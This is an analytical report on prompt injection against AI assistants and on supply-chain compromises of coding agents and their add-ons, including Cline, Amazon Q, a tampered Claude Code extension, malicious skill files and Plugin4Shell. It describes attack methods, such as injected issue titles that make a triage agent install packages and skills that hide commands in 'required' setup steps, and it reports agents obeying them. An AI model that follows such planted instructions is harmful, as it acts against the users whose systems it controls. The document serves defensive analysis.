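All the models in the Gray Swan competition are now old, and newer ones resist the same kind of attack much better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. The figure was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. Anthropic published these results about its own product, though Gray Swan supplied the general test.

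These results look less reassuring when the attacker adapts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, share notes, and revise their text after every failure. The attackers had to make an agent with an ordinary task, such as booking a tutoring session, perform one exact, unrelated action, such as recording a blood pressure reading. Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest of the seven models tested, resisted in 66% of scenarios, while the other six resisted in only 1% to 10%.

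| Target | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeded in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Chen and colleagues, rewritten attacks | 64 | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Chen and colleagues, rewritten attacks | 64 | 65.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Kurakin and colleagues, team of agents | 150 | 13% |
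| Gemini 4 Argon | Kurakin and colleagues, team of agents | 320 | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Kurakin and colleagues, team of agents | 320 | 90% |

The tests differ too much to support a ranking across companies. But Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each appear in two of them, and both did far worse against attackers who had more attempts and rewrote their text after each failure.

The Google figures probably overstate the danger to people who use Gemini, because the researchers had switched off the real product's defences around the model. The attacks also had harmless goals, which may have made them easier. A model that has learned to refuse to send passwords to strangers has no such reason to refuse to record a blood pressure reading. Kurakin and colleagues chose those goals to measure whether models ignore outside instructions in general, and they point out that a criminal can assemble a harmful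 result from innocent steps. A ransomware attack, for example, can consist of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, each of which is a routine task.

Resistance also depended on the attacking model. With 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against itself in 13% of scenarios, while none of the weaker attacking models succeeded in more than about 3%. Argon is therefore secure partly because few attackers have a model as capable. That advantage may not last, since downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones.

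The better models mostly resisted attacks that aimed to change something, such as by sending a message or editing a file. Chen and colleagues' rewritten attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 41% of the tasks that aimed for a corrupted answer, but in only 8% of those that aimed for a change. For the weaker models, the difference between the two kinds of task was small.

### What repeated attempts add up to

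A low success rate is less comforting when an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At the lowest attack success rate in the Gray Swan competition, 0.5%, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000.

Real attempts don't follow this formula. The next table compares the formula with published results. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 operating a screen without extra safeguards come from VentureBeat.

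| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Observed | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

The main reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 9.4% chance of succeeding against half of the targets and no chance against the rest. The average success rate is 4.7%, but even a thousand attempts on each target would succeed against only half of them. Repeating similar wording adds little once a model has refused it. A provider that notices the attempts can also block the account or fix the weakness.

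An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one. Chen and colleagues' software did this, raising success rates from a few percent to as much as 95%.

The 0.5% success rate is better read as the effort needed to find a working attack, about 200 attempts, than as the danger from each email. It is an average over everything participants tried, most of which was useless. An attacker can search privately, against their own account, and send out only the text that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

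Once the attacker has the text, the outcomes of the emails are also correlated, because the same words reach the same model in every mailbox. A campaign will therefore tend to fail almost everywhere or succeed widely. Differences in users' requests and permissions reduce this correlation, but it is what makes heavy reliance on one assistant dangerous in the loss model above.

### Training and filters

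Providers train models on examples of injections so that they learn to ignore them. This has clearly helped. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers' success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The user doesn't have to wait, approve anything or pay extra, and the model needn't become less useful. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), which tests attacks that tamper with the user's task, attackers succeeded 20.6% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 11.1% against Sonnet 4.5, while both completed about 98% of ordinary tasks. (The two models differ in many other ways, so training against injections may not explain all of the improvement.)

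A simpler defense is to mark outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, but this made little difference in the same experiments. The attack success rate fell from 23.2% to 22.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1% to 8.1% for Sonnet 4.5, and did not fall for Kimi K2.5. This is roughly what one would expect if models rely more on how text sounds than on how it is labeled.

Filters inspect a page or email before the model acts on it. They are useful because models often recognise an injection when asked but follow it anyway. However, filters also raise false alarms. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra missed about 4% of injections in raw web pages but flagged 14% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4% of clean pages but missed about a fifth of the attacks. Using leading models as filters cost between $19 and $181 per thousand pages.

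Perplexity's own small detector did better on both counts. It flagged 1.4% of clean pages, missed about 2% of attacks, and cost 18 cents per thousand pages. Perplexity had trained it on pages from the same collection, so it may do worse elsewhere. If only one page in a thousand contained an injection, the detector would raise about 14 false alarms for each real one, and users would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

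Published defences have a poor record once attackers adapt to them. Kurakin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues that beat twelve popular defences, raising attackers' success from near zero to more than 90%. *CounterSteer* (2026) compares several defences on small open models, against software that rewrites each attack up to six times:

| Defence | Attack success, gpt-oss-20b | Attack success, Qwen3-30B |
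|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 73% |
| PromptGuard-2, a filter | 53% | 67% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 17% | 36% |
| SecAlign, extra training | 16% | Not tested |
| CounterSteer, which adjusts the model's internal activity | 18% | 19% |

CounterSteer's developers made this comparison, so their method's good results need confirmation. The results for the two filters are more informative because they show that filters of the same general kind can perform very differently. A buyer who sees only a test with fixed attacks cannot tell them apart.

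Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* presents the company's combination of training, filters and other safeguards as a way to make attacks harder and more expensive. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) adds that prompt injection can't be solved once and then left alone.

### Separating instructions from data

Training and filters both depend on a model's judgment. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, tries to make some attacks impossible even if that judgment is wrong. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted emails and web pages but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks those sources against rules before each action.

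Suppose the user asks an assistant to pay this month's electricity bill. The first model plans to find the bill, extract the amount and account number, and make one payment. If the email with the bill also contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger, the assistant doesn't forward it, because the plan has no such step and the model that read the email cannot add one. A rule can also block payments to an account number that appears only in an email.

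But the second model still reads hostile text and can still return a false result. In the hidden deadline example, the software would stop the model from marking the message as read, since the user asked only for a summary, but might not stop the model from leaving the message out. Reading each email separately would help, because the attacker's text would then never appear beside the message it is supposed to hide.

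An assistant that fixes its plan before reading is less flexible. It can't easily handle a request such as "do whatever my accountant's email asks", where the user does want it to take instructions from an email. Someone also has to write the rules. FIDES, a related design, labels information by its source and restricts where it may go, while Conseca has a model write rules to suit each task, which saves labour but puts some trust back in the model. Even so, these designs look like the best prospect for high-risk actions, because persistence doesn't help an attacker add a step that the program lacks.

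### Permissions and confirmation

Narrow permissions limit what an attacker gains from a successful injection. An assistant that can read mail but not send or change it could still write a misleading summary, but it couldn't mark the deadline email as read or forward it. ChatGPT's connection to Gmail, as described earlier, asks for permission to read and send together, so its users can't easily choose read-only access. The Grok case also shows that permission to open any web address can serve as permission to send data, because the assistant can put the data in the address.

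Where an assistant is used can matter more than which model it runs on. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment, but most persistent attackers succeeded when the same model operated a screen. Such constraints limit what the assistant can do, which defeats the purpose for some people, but few need the same assistant to read unfamiliar websites and have their bank login at the same time.

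Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, was impressed that some 6,000 attempts against one assistant had all failed, but he still advised against any deployment in which an injection could do irreversible damage. If those attempts had been independent and typical, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%, but a more sophisticated attacker's attempts wouldn't be typical. Irreversibility seems the right criterion, since a user can restore an archived message but can't undo a stranger's reading of a password.

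User confirmation works best at that same line. People who approve dozens of requests a day mostly stop reading them, as the experiment with Claude Code showed, so an assistant should ask rarely and only when the action is hard to undo. The software around the model should fill in the recipient and the amount on the confirmation screen, because a hijacked model may describe a payment to the attacker as the electricity bill.

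Asking users to confirm an assistant's actions doesn't help when the assistant leaves an urgent email out of a summary, because leaving something out doesn't trigger a confirmation request. To catch the omission, users would have to check their inboxes from time to time, which is the work they had hoped to hand over.

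## Tampered releases and add-ons

Chat apps, editor extensions and command-line tools usually update themselves in the background, and the new version gets whatever access the old one had. If an attacker has altered the update, the user has no fake website or suspicious email to notice.

### How an update reaches a device

For a typical coding assistant, an update takes this route:

1. Developers change the source code, which they keep in a repository, often on GitHub.
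2. A build system, usually an automated server, collects the code and the outside packages it depends on and turns them into a finished program.
3. The server uploads the program to a marketplace or package registry, using a token that proves it may publish under the product's name.
4. The marketplace gives out copies, often from a cache, a store of ready files that makes downloads faster.
5. The user's device finds the new version, downloads it and installs it, generally without asking.

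Attackers have tampered with software at several stages of its release. They changed the source code of Amazon Q, the build of SolarWinds' Orion, the published package of Cline and a marketplace's stored copy of Claude Code. A careful review of each product's source code could have caught only the change to Amazon Q.

The best-known precedent is the attack on SolarWinds, which sold Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2020, attackers planted software on the company's build server that swapped in an altered file whenever the server built Orion. The American government later identified the attackers as Russian intelligence officers. Developers who read the code in the repository saw nothing wrong, and SolarWinds signed the altered program as genuine. About 18,000 customers received it. The attackers went on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100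 companies, according to the White House, or less than 1% of those who had installed the update.

The altered version lay dormant for up to two weeks before it contacted the attackers, who then chose which networks to enter. They never entered most recipients' systems, though those recipients still had to search for intruders. The attackers were selective because they were spies, with particular targets and limited staff. Criminals with the same access would have wanted money from as many of the 18,000 recipients as possible.

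### Three altered coding assistants

All three of the following cases involve assistants for programmers.

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that works inside the code editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the build configuration contained a GitHub token with too much access. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. The code was meant to give the assistant written instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but a syntax error kept it from running.

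That attack combined a tampered release with hijacking. The victim's assistant could already destroy files if told to, so the attacker didn't need to write a program to do it.

The Cline case started with a hijacked assistant and ended with a tampered release. Cline is an open-source coding agent, and in December 2025 its developers set up a second agent, running on Claude, to sort bug reports on GitHub. The security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) found in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could take over the sorting agent, because the title of each report went straight into its prompt and it could run commands. In the title of a report, Khan wrote that a tool had failed and that the agent had to install a helper package first. Installing the package ran code he had chosen.

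The sorting agent had no permission to publish Cline, but it shared a cache with the job that published a test version every night. An attacker could fill that cache with more than ten gigabytes of junk, causing GitHub to discard the real files, and then replace them with altered ones. When the nightly job loaded the altered files, they would expose its publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish the ordinary version of Cline, because the marketplaces granted permissions for a whole publisher or package, including both test and ordinary releases.

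Khan tried the malicious title on a copy of the repository, and it worked every time, even though the model, Claude Opus 4.5, resisted 99.5% of attacks in the Gray Swan competition. One likely reason is that the title reached the model inside the request that Cline's developers had written, whereas a planted email arrives as the output of a tool. Installing a package is also a normal task for a coding agent.

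Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply to several messages, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*. Cline then tried to revoke its publishing tokens but deleted the wrong one for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The next day Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone who claimed to have working tokens, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February an attacker used the npm token that was still active to publish Cline 2.3.0.

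Khan only presumes that this attacker used the flaw he found. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a later investigation, concludes that the attacker came across Khan's test code before Khan published his findings and used it against Cline.

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that the altered version was available for about eight hours and had about 4,000 downloads. The number of people was probably lower, since automated servers also download packages. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without asking. OpenClaw is a real product, not malware, but it can run commands, and these users hadn't chosen to give it access to their computers. The attack affected only the command-line version of Cline and not the far more popular editor extension, although the attacker might have had tokens for that too.

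The most recent case involved Claude Code, though Anthropic's own systems were not at fault. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, runs a marketplace for extensions, including Anthropic's. Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October 2026 said that an altered copy of the Claude Code extension had been available there that day from about 2:27am to 1:35pm Pacific time. The altered copy affected at most 5,000 users.

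The notice originally named only version 2.1.313. A revision the next morning added version 2.1.312. The revision also appears in Cursor's Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*. For most of a day, someone with 2.1.312 could have read the notice and wrongly concluded that they were safe. Cursor's test for infection would still have worked for them, because it looked for the attacker's login key, not a version number.

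On 13 November, Cursor published *An update on our recent security incident*, its first explanation of how the attacker got in. The attacker had obtained a key that Cursor gave to Fireworks, a company that trains and runs models for others. The key gave access to a store of records from Cursor's coding agents' sessions. A few of the records contained users' or staff members' login credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to reach some of Cursor's internal tools, found another credential there, and used it to put the altered extension in the marketplace's cache. Open VSX, the public registry from which Cursor copies extensions, never had the malicious version.

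David (2026) adds in *Fireworks AI Breach* that Fireworks had noticed unauthorised use of its credentials on 6 October, more than three weeks before the altered extension appeared. Uber and Notion also trace breaches to the same supplier. Most Cursor users had never heard of Fireworks, so they could hardly have considered this risk when choosing an editor.

The extension ran the attacker's code as soon as the editor loaded it, before the user had asked Claude anything. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) reports that the code added the attacker's key to the list of keys that may log in through SSH, the standard tool for controlling a computer remotely. It then tried to switch SSH on and opened a connection to the attacker's server. On a Mac, the code first checked whether remote login was off. Without administrator rights, this check returns an error message. The code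 took any result that didn't contain "Off" to mean that remote login was already on, so it never tried to switch it on.

Cursor's notice says the break-in would have failed except in the rare case that someone started the editor as an administrator. Hall is less reassuring, because the bug makes no difference on a Mac whose owner already uses remote login, as some programmers do.

| Case | Way in | Time available | People exposed | Payload | Why damage was limited |
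|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | GitHub token with too much access | AWS gave no figure | AWS gave no figure | Instructions to delete files and cloud resources | A syntax error kept the code from running |
| Cline, February 2026 | Publishing token, probably stolen through prompt injection | About 8 hours | About 4,000 downloads | Installed the agent OpenClaw | The added agent was not malware, and the editor extension was unaffected |
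| Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace, October 2026 | Credentials stolen after a supplier's breach | About 11 hours | At most 5,000 users | Remote login for the attacker | Bugs, missing administrator rights, and the shutdown of the attacker's server |

It was largely luck that the harm wasn't worse. An editor extension has the same access to files as the person using the editor, so the code in Cursor's marketplace could have copied source code and saved passwords immediately, without any remote login. The code collected the names of environment variables, where programmers often keep secret keys, but not their contents. A more competent attacker would have done far more harm to those 5,000 people in the same 11 hours.

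Only a small share of these products' users have been exposed so far. Cline had celebrated five million installs, and the attacker reached perhaps a thousandth of that number. Nobody has yet delivered a tampered update to most users of a leading assistant, so the worst case in the loss model above remains hypothetical. However, an attacker who could apparently have altered any extension in Cursor's marketplace chose Claude Code, which is weak evidence that a famous name attracts attacks even when its owner's security is good.

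### Add-ons inherit the assistant's access

Attackers can also reach users of a genuine assistant through its add-ons. A skill is a folder of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent reads when it needs to do a particular kind of task. A plug-in can bundle several skills with connections to outside tools. Red Hat (2026) warns that plug-ins for Claude Code run with all the user's permissions and without a sandbox to separate them from the rest of the computer. A plug-in that formats documents can therefore read the same private keys as the agent.

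Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, tested what happens after someone installs a bad skill. They had six language models each disguise 471 harmful commands as parts of useful skills, producing 2,826 files. A typical file placed the harmful command in a "required" preparation step that the agent was supposed to run before any other work. The researchers then gave the skills to two coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

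Gemini CLI tried to run the harmful command about 96% of the time, and Qwen Code did so in 72% to 74% of runs. Which model had written the skill made almost no difference. The agents explicitly recognised a danger in only 2% of runs. When an attack failed, it was usually because the agent had overlooked the preparation step or had mentioned it without carrying it out, so most of these failures are not evidence of good judgement. Qwen Code sometimes declined a step because it was unrelated to the task, which Gemini CLI never did. Checking whether a step belongs to the task may be more useful than looking for danger, since it requires no knowledge of malware.

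The narrow range around Qwen Code's figure understates the uncertainty. Three AI judges decided whether each attack had worked, and on Qwen Code's runs they agreed no more often than they would by chance, although their majority verdicts matched people's well in a sample. The study didn't include Claude Code or Codex. Because the researchers made the skills themselves, the results also don't show how often users encounter malicious ones.

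Yang and colleagues cite a survey by Liu and colleagues, which examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. Someone who installed 20 at random would have a 3% chance of getting at least one. Other counts are higher. *SkillGate* (2026) mentions reports of 1,184 malicious skills in February 2026, and another survey that Yang and colleagues cite found critical security flaws in 13.4% of the skills on one registry, ClawHub. That percentage is higher partly because security flaws are often mistakes. As with the browser extensions, all these figures count files, not installations.

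A skill can also become malicious after its users have checked it. Marketplaces usually protect against this by pinning a plug-in, so that the agent installs only one exact version. The pin is a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one state of the code. Reviewers can examine that state, and whatever the plug-in's owner does later should have no effect.

In September 2026 the security company AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that four leading coding agents asked for the pinned version of a plug-in but never checked that they had received it. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this. Git, the software that manages the code, lets people name separate lines of work, called branches. An attacker who controls a plug-in's repository creates a branch whose name is the approved version's 40-character hash and puts malicious code in it. When the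 agent asks for the hash, Git returns the branch, but the record still shows the approved version.

Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot all had this flaw, and Gemini CLI had a close variant. The user didn't have to click on anything. The attacker did need control of the plug-in's repository, but this is less of an obstacle than it sounds. AIR had earlier reported on 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, that fell to takeovers of the repositories behind them. (AIR sells a vetted marketplace for add-ons, so it benefits if companies distrust the open ones.)

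Anthropic fixed the flaw in June and OpenAI by August. As of late September, Digital Matters could find no fix for Copilot, and Google had decided not to repair Gemini CLI, which it is retiring for most users. The four companies had independently made essentially the same mistake, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Someone who used two of these agents to avoid depending on one company would have had the flaw in both.

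Red Hat says plug-in updates have no pinning, which seems to contradict AIR. The likely explanation is that pins are optional. If the marketplace's catalogue doesn't include one, the agent installs whatever the owner's repository contains at that moment, and fixing Plugin4Shell doesn't prevent this.

Add-ons are also becoming interchangeable. In August 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Cursor's parent company published a common format for them, according to *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026). The format saves honest developers from writing a separate plug-in for each assistant, but it also lets an attacker target several assistants with one plug-in, which would make them more likely to be compromised together.

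### What each defence would have stopped

None of the usual defences would have worked in all four of the software incidents:

| Defence | SolarWinds | Amazon Q | Cline | Cursor's marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning an earlier version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the pinned version was one of the altered two |
| Waiting one day | No | Unknown | Yes | Only if the wait started when the altered copy appeared |
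| Publishing without long-lived tokens | No | Perhaps | Probably | No |
| Staged rollout | Unlikely | It would have reached fewer people | Only if the registry enforced it | No |
| Marketplace review | Unlikely | Perhaps | Probably | No, because the altered copy skipped it |

Pinning is the strongest of these in the short term. Khan advised Cline's users to pin a known good version and turn off automatic updates, and anyone who followed that advice avoided version 2.3.0 a week later. But the altered extensions in Cursor's marketplace had the same version numbers as genuine releases, so a programmer who had pinned version number 2.1.313 and installed it on a new laptop that day would apparently have received the attacker's copy. Pinning a hash of Anthropic's own file would have prevented this, provided that the editor checked the hash. Checking Anthropic's signature on the user's device could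 have done the same.

Publishing without long-lived tokens addresses Cline's mistake. The build server proves its identity to the registry for each release and receives a credential that expires within minutes, instead of storing a token that works until someone revokes it. A thief who copied such a credential in early February could not have used it on the 17th. However, Khan's method ran code inside the publishing job, so an attacker could still have published a bad version during that job. Cline also required a maintainer to approve ordinary releases, but this didn't help because the stolen token allowed publishing directly to the registry. That approval would offer little protection unless registries refused tokens altogether.

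Expiring credentials would have helped in Cursor's case too, though at a different stage. The agent records that Fireworks could read were mostly from 2025, so at least some of the credentials in them were probably many months old by October 2026 and still worked.

A staged rollout sends a new version to a small group first and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. Its value depends on how easily people notice a problem. Suppose each person who installs a bad update has a probability p of noticing and reporting it, and that the provider then needs R hours to withdraw it. If λ people install the update every hour, the expected number exposed is roughly

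1/p + λR.

The number of people who get a tampered update is the number who install it before somebody reports it plus the number who install it while the provider responds. Only the second number depends on the speed of the rollout. Suppose ten million users update over 24 hours, one in a thousand notices the problem, and the provider takes three hours to respond. About 1.25 million people would get the tampered version. If the provider had offered it to only 1% of users on the first day, the number would be about 13,500.

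A staged rollout works well for faulty updates like CrowdStrike's, which people notice immediately, but poorly for spying. If only one user in a million would notice the spying, a first group of 100,000 has about a 10% chance of including such a person. If nobody in that group notices, the provider sends the update to everyone. Orion's attackers went undetected for about nine months after the first altered updates. An attacker who holds the publishing token can also skip the rollout schedule if only the provider follows it, so the marketplace would have to impose the schedule on every publisher.

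Marketplaces can also inspect what they distribute. WordPress, whose software runs a large share of the world's websites, automatically checks every new plug-in release in its directory before distributing it, according to its handbook page *Automated Security Review*. Such a check would have had a good chance of catching Cline 2.3.0, whose only change was a line that installed an unrelated program. Skills are harder to check. *SkillGate* points out that they are plain text, which ordinary code scanners ignore, and proposes a classifier that reads each skill before the agent does. But attackers can keep rewriting a skill until it passes the classifier, as they can with filters for prompt injection.

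Review also protects only the code that passes through it. The altered Claude Code extension went directly into Cursor's cache, bypassing any check on new submissions. Plugin4Shell let attackers swap the code after reviewers had approved it. In both cases, the device's software needed to compare the code it received with what the reviewers or the publisher had approved.

### Waiting for an update or installing it at once

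Security advice has long been to install updates quickly, because many of them fix holes that attackers can use. This conflicts with another sensible precaution, which is to wait until other people have had time to find out whether a new version is malicious. The package manager pnpm, for instance, has a setting that refuses any version younger than a chosen age.

If a tampered release and a break-in through an unpatched hole do equal harm, waiting is worthwhile when

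tampered releases per year × share withdrawn during the wait > urgent fixes per year × chance of an attack through the hole during the wait.

Take an assistant that has one tampered release every five years and six urgent fixes a year. Suppose that its provider withdraws 90% of tampered releases within a day and 95% within a week. Suppose also that attackers need time to work out how to use a hole, so the chance that they attack a given user through it is 0.1% on the first day after the fix and 1% on each later day. All these numbers are invented, but they give an idea of how the two risks change:

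| Wait | Tampered releases avoided per year | Break-ins added per year |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.18 | 0.006 |
| One week | 0.19 | 0.37 |

Waiting a day to install an update avoids nearly all the tampered releases that waiting a week would, with a small fraction of the exposure to unpatched security holes. The incidents with known durations support the claim about tampered releases, since Cline's bad version lasted eight hours and Cursor's eleven. The claim about exposure is less certain. With these numbers, waiting a day stops being worthwhile if attackers reach more than 3% of users on the first day. That would be extraordinary for a hole nobody had known about, but it is much more plausible for one that criminals were already exploiting when the fix came out. A model that is good at hacking may also be able to turn a published fix into an attack within hours.

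How a provider announces a fix also matters. Anthropic released its fix for Plugin4Shell on 16 June, and Digital Matters notes that none of the nine items in the release notes mentioned it. AIR didn't publish the flaw until 17 September, so a user who waited even a month to update probably lost very little. By contrast, OpenAI's public changelog for Codex included an item about verifying plug-in hashes, which would have shown an attentive attacker where to look. Leaving a fix out of the release notes protects people who update late, but administrators who rely on those notes to decide what to install can't tell that the update is urgent.

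One compromise is to delay ordinary updates and install urgent ones immediately, with someone other than the publisher, such as the marketplace's security staff, confirming which are urgent. The publisher's own label isn't enough, because an attacker who can publish a tampered release can also mark it as urgent. The confirmation would have to come within hours, at any time of day. Providers of AI assistants have an advantage over most software companies because much of their product runs on their own servers. They can often switch off a vulnerable feature while users wait for the update.

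Waiting a day to install a new release can still help even if every user does it. No victim would raise the alarm on the first day, but security companies can download and test the release, and publishers can notice one that they didn't make. An attacker could still get around the delay by having the malware do nothing for a few days, as the altered version of Orion did, although a scanner that reads the code might find it anyway.

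Immediate updates are probably better for a chat app on a phone, because the phone limits what a bad version could reach. A delay of about a day makes more sense for editor extensions and command-line agents, which can usually read everything the user can. Add-ons can wait longer than the agent that runs them, since a skill that already works seldom needs an urgent fix. Users of Claude Code and Codex, for example, had to update the agent itself to fix the vulnerability behind Plugin4Shell, but had no reason to update their plug-ins.

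## Signing keys and the proof that an app is genuine

Anyone can copy an assistant's name and logo, but only someone with the provider's private signing key can make a device accept a program as the provider's own. OpenAI replaced its Mac signing keys twice in the spring of 2026 because attackers might have copied them. After the first replacement, some Macs began flagging genuine copies of ChatGPT as malware.

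### How a Mac checks an app

A publisher has a pair of keys, which are long numbers with a mathematical link. It keeps the private key secret and lets everyone have the public key. An app from the publisher's own website, outside Apple's App Store, goes through these steps:

1. The publisher computes the program's hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program.
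2. The publisher uses its private key to turn the hash into a signature. It attaches the signature to the program along with a certificate, in which Apple confirms whose public key this is.
3. The publisher sends the program to Apple for notarization. Apple's servers scan it for known malware and, if they find none, issue a ticket.
4. When a user first opens the app, the Mac computes the hash again, uses the public key to check it against the signature, and looks for the ticket.

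According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, the signature proves that nobody has tampered with the program since the developer signed it. The notarization ticket proves only that Apple received a copy and found no known malware, so new malware can get one. Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* explains that notarization also leaves a record, which a publisher whose key leaks can use to find programs it never released.

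Apple can revoke a developer's certificate, after which users can't install anything that relies on it, according to Apple's *Certificates*. It can also revoke the ticket of a single program. In the App Store, Apple signs the apps itself, so it can block one app without revoking the developer's certificate, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *A brief history of code signing on Macs* (2025). Apps already in the store keep working if the developer's certificate is revoked.

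### What a thief could do with the key

A certificate is public, so the danger in what people often call a "stolen certificate" is that someone has copied the private key that goes with it. Quinn, an Apple support engineer, warns in the unofficial guide *The Care and Feeding of Developer ID* that anyone who has both the certificate and the key can sign code as the publisher.

The thief still has to get the program to users. A signing key doesn't give access to OpenAI's download servers, so the thief would need an advert, a convincing email or a separate break-in to the update channel. The program also needs a ticket from Apple, and requesting one would leave a record. Without a ticket, the thief has to persuade each victim to override the Mac's warning. Since 2024, that has required opening the Settings app and entering a password, steps that Tsai (2024), in *Sequoia Removes Gatekeeper Contextual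 Menu Override*, expected few people to work out on their own.

Most criminals don't need a stolen signing key. The fake installers described earlier worked by getting people to paste a command. A stolen key is more useful against people and organisations that check signatures. OpenAI tells businesses they can identify its Mac apps by a Team ID, which stays the same when the certificate changes. This saves administrators work, but a company that checks only the Team ID would also let in a program signed with a stolen key until Apple blocked the program.

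### Malicious code in the signing job

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to fetch data over the web. In March 2026 attackers posing as a company invited its maintainer, Jason Saayman, to a fake Slack workspace and got him to install malware. They then took over the accounts he was logged in to, according to Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026). On 31 March they published two malicious versions of the library. The news site Axios, which is unrelated to the library, reports in *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* that Google linked the wider campaign to a North Korean group.

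One of those versions, 1.14.1, ran in the automated job that signs OpenAI's Mac apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the job had access to the signing certificate and notarization credentials for ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the desktop and command-line versions of Codex. OpenAI traced the failure to a configuration mistake: the job used a floating tag, a label that can later point to different code, instead of a pinned version, and it set no minimum age for new packages.

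OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not copied the key, partly because of when the code ran and when the job loaded the key, but it treated the key as stolen. With an outside forensics firm, it checked every notarization under the old certificate and found nothing unexpected. It also found no altered apps and no sign that anyone had accessed user data.

These checks offer less reassurance about malware without a ticket than about malware with one. A thief could sign a program and send it to a few victims without submitting it to Apple, and Apple's record would not include it.

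OpenAI announced all this on 10 April and set 8 May as the date for revoking the old certificate.

### Signing keys in code repositories

Three days after that date, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers and, through them, some of the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from these repositories, which also contained signing certificates for iOS, macOS, Windows and Android.

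OpenAI did not say whether the attackers had taken any of the signing keys, but it replaced them all. It again found no malware signed with its certificates, no changes to its published software and no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data.

After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun introducing a minimum age for packages and checks on where they came from. The two computers had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI believes would have stopped the download. This gap is fairly forgivable, because six weeks is a short time to change every computer in a large company. It is harder to see why code repositories held signing keys at all. Quinn's guide advises publishers to give only the people who handle releases access to these keys.

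Mac users now had until 12 June to update again. The May notice was also easy to misread. It listed the last versions with the old certificate, which users had to replace, whereas in April OpenAI had listed the earliest versions with the new certificate, which were safe to keep.

### Revoking at once or waiting

Both times, OpenAI said it waited because revoking the certificate immediately could have stopped people from installing or first opening genuine apps. The delay gave those apps time to update. OpenAI had also arranged with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificate, so a Mac would refuse a thief's program by default. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

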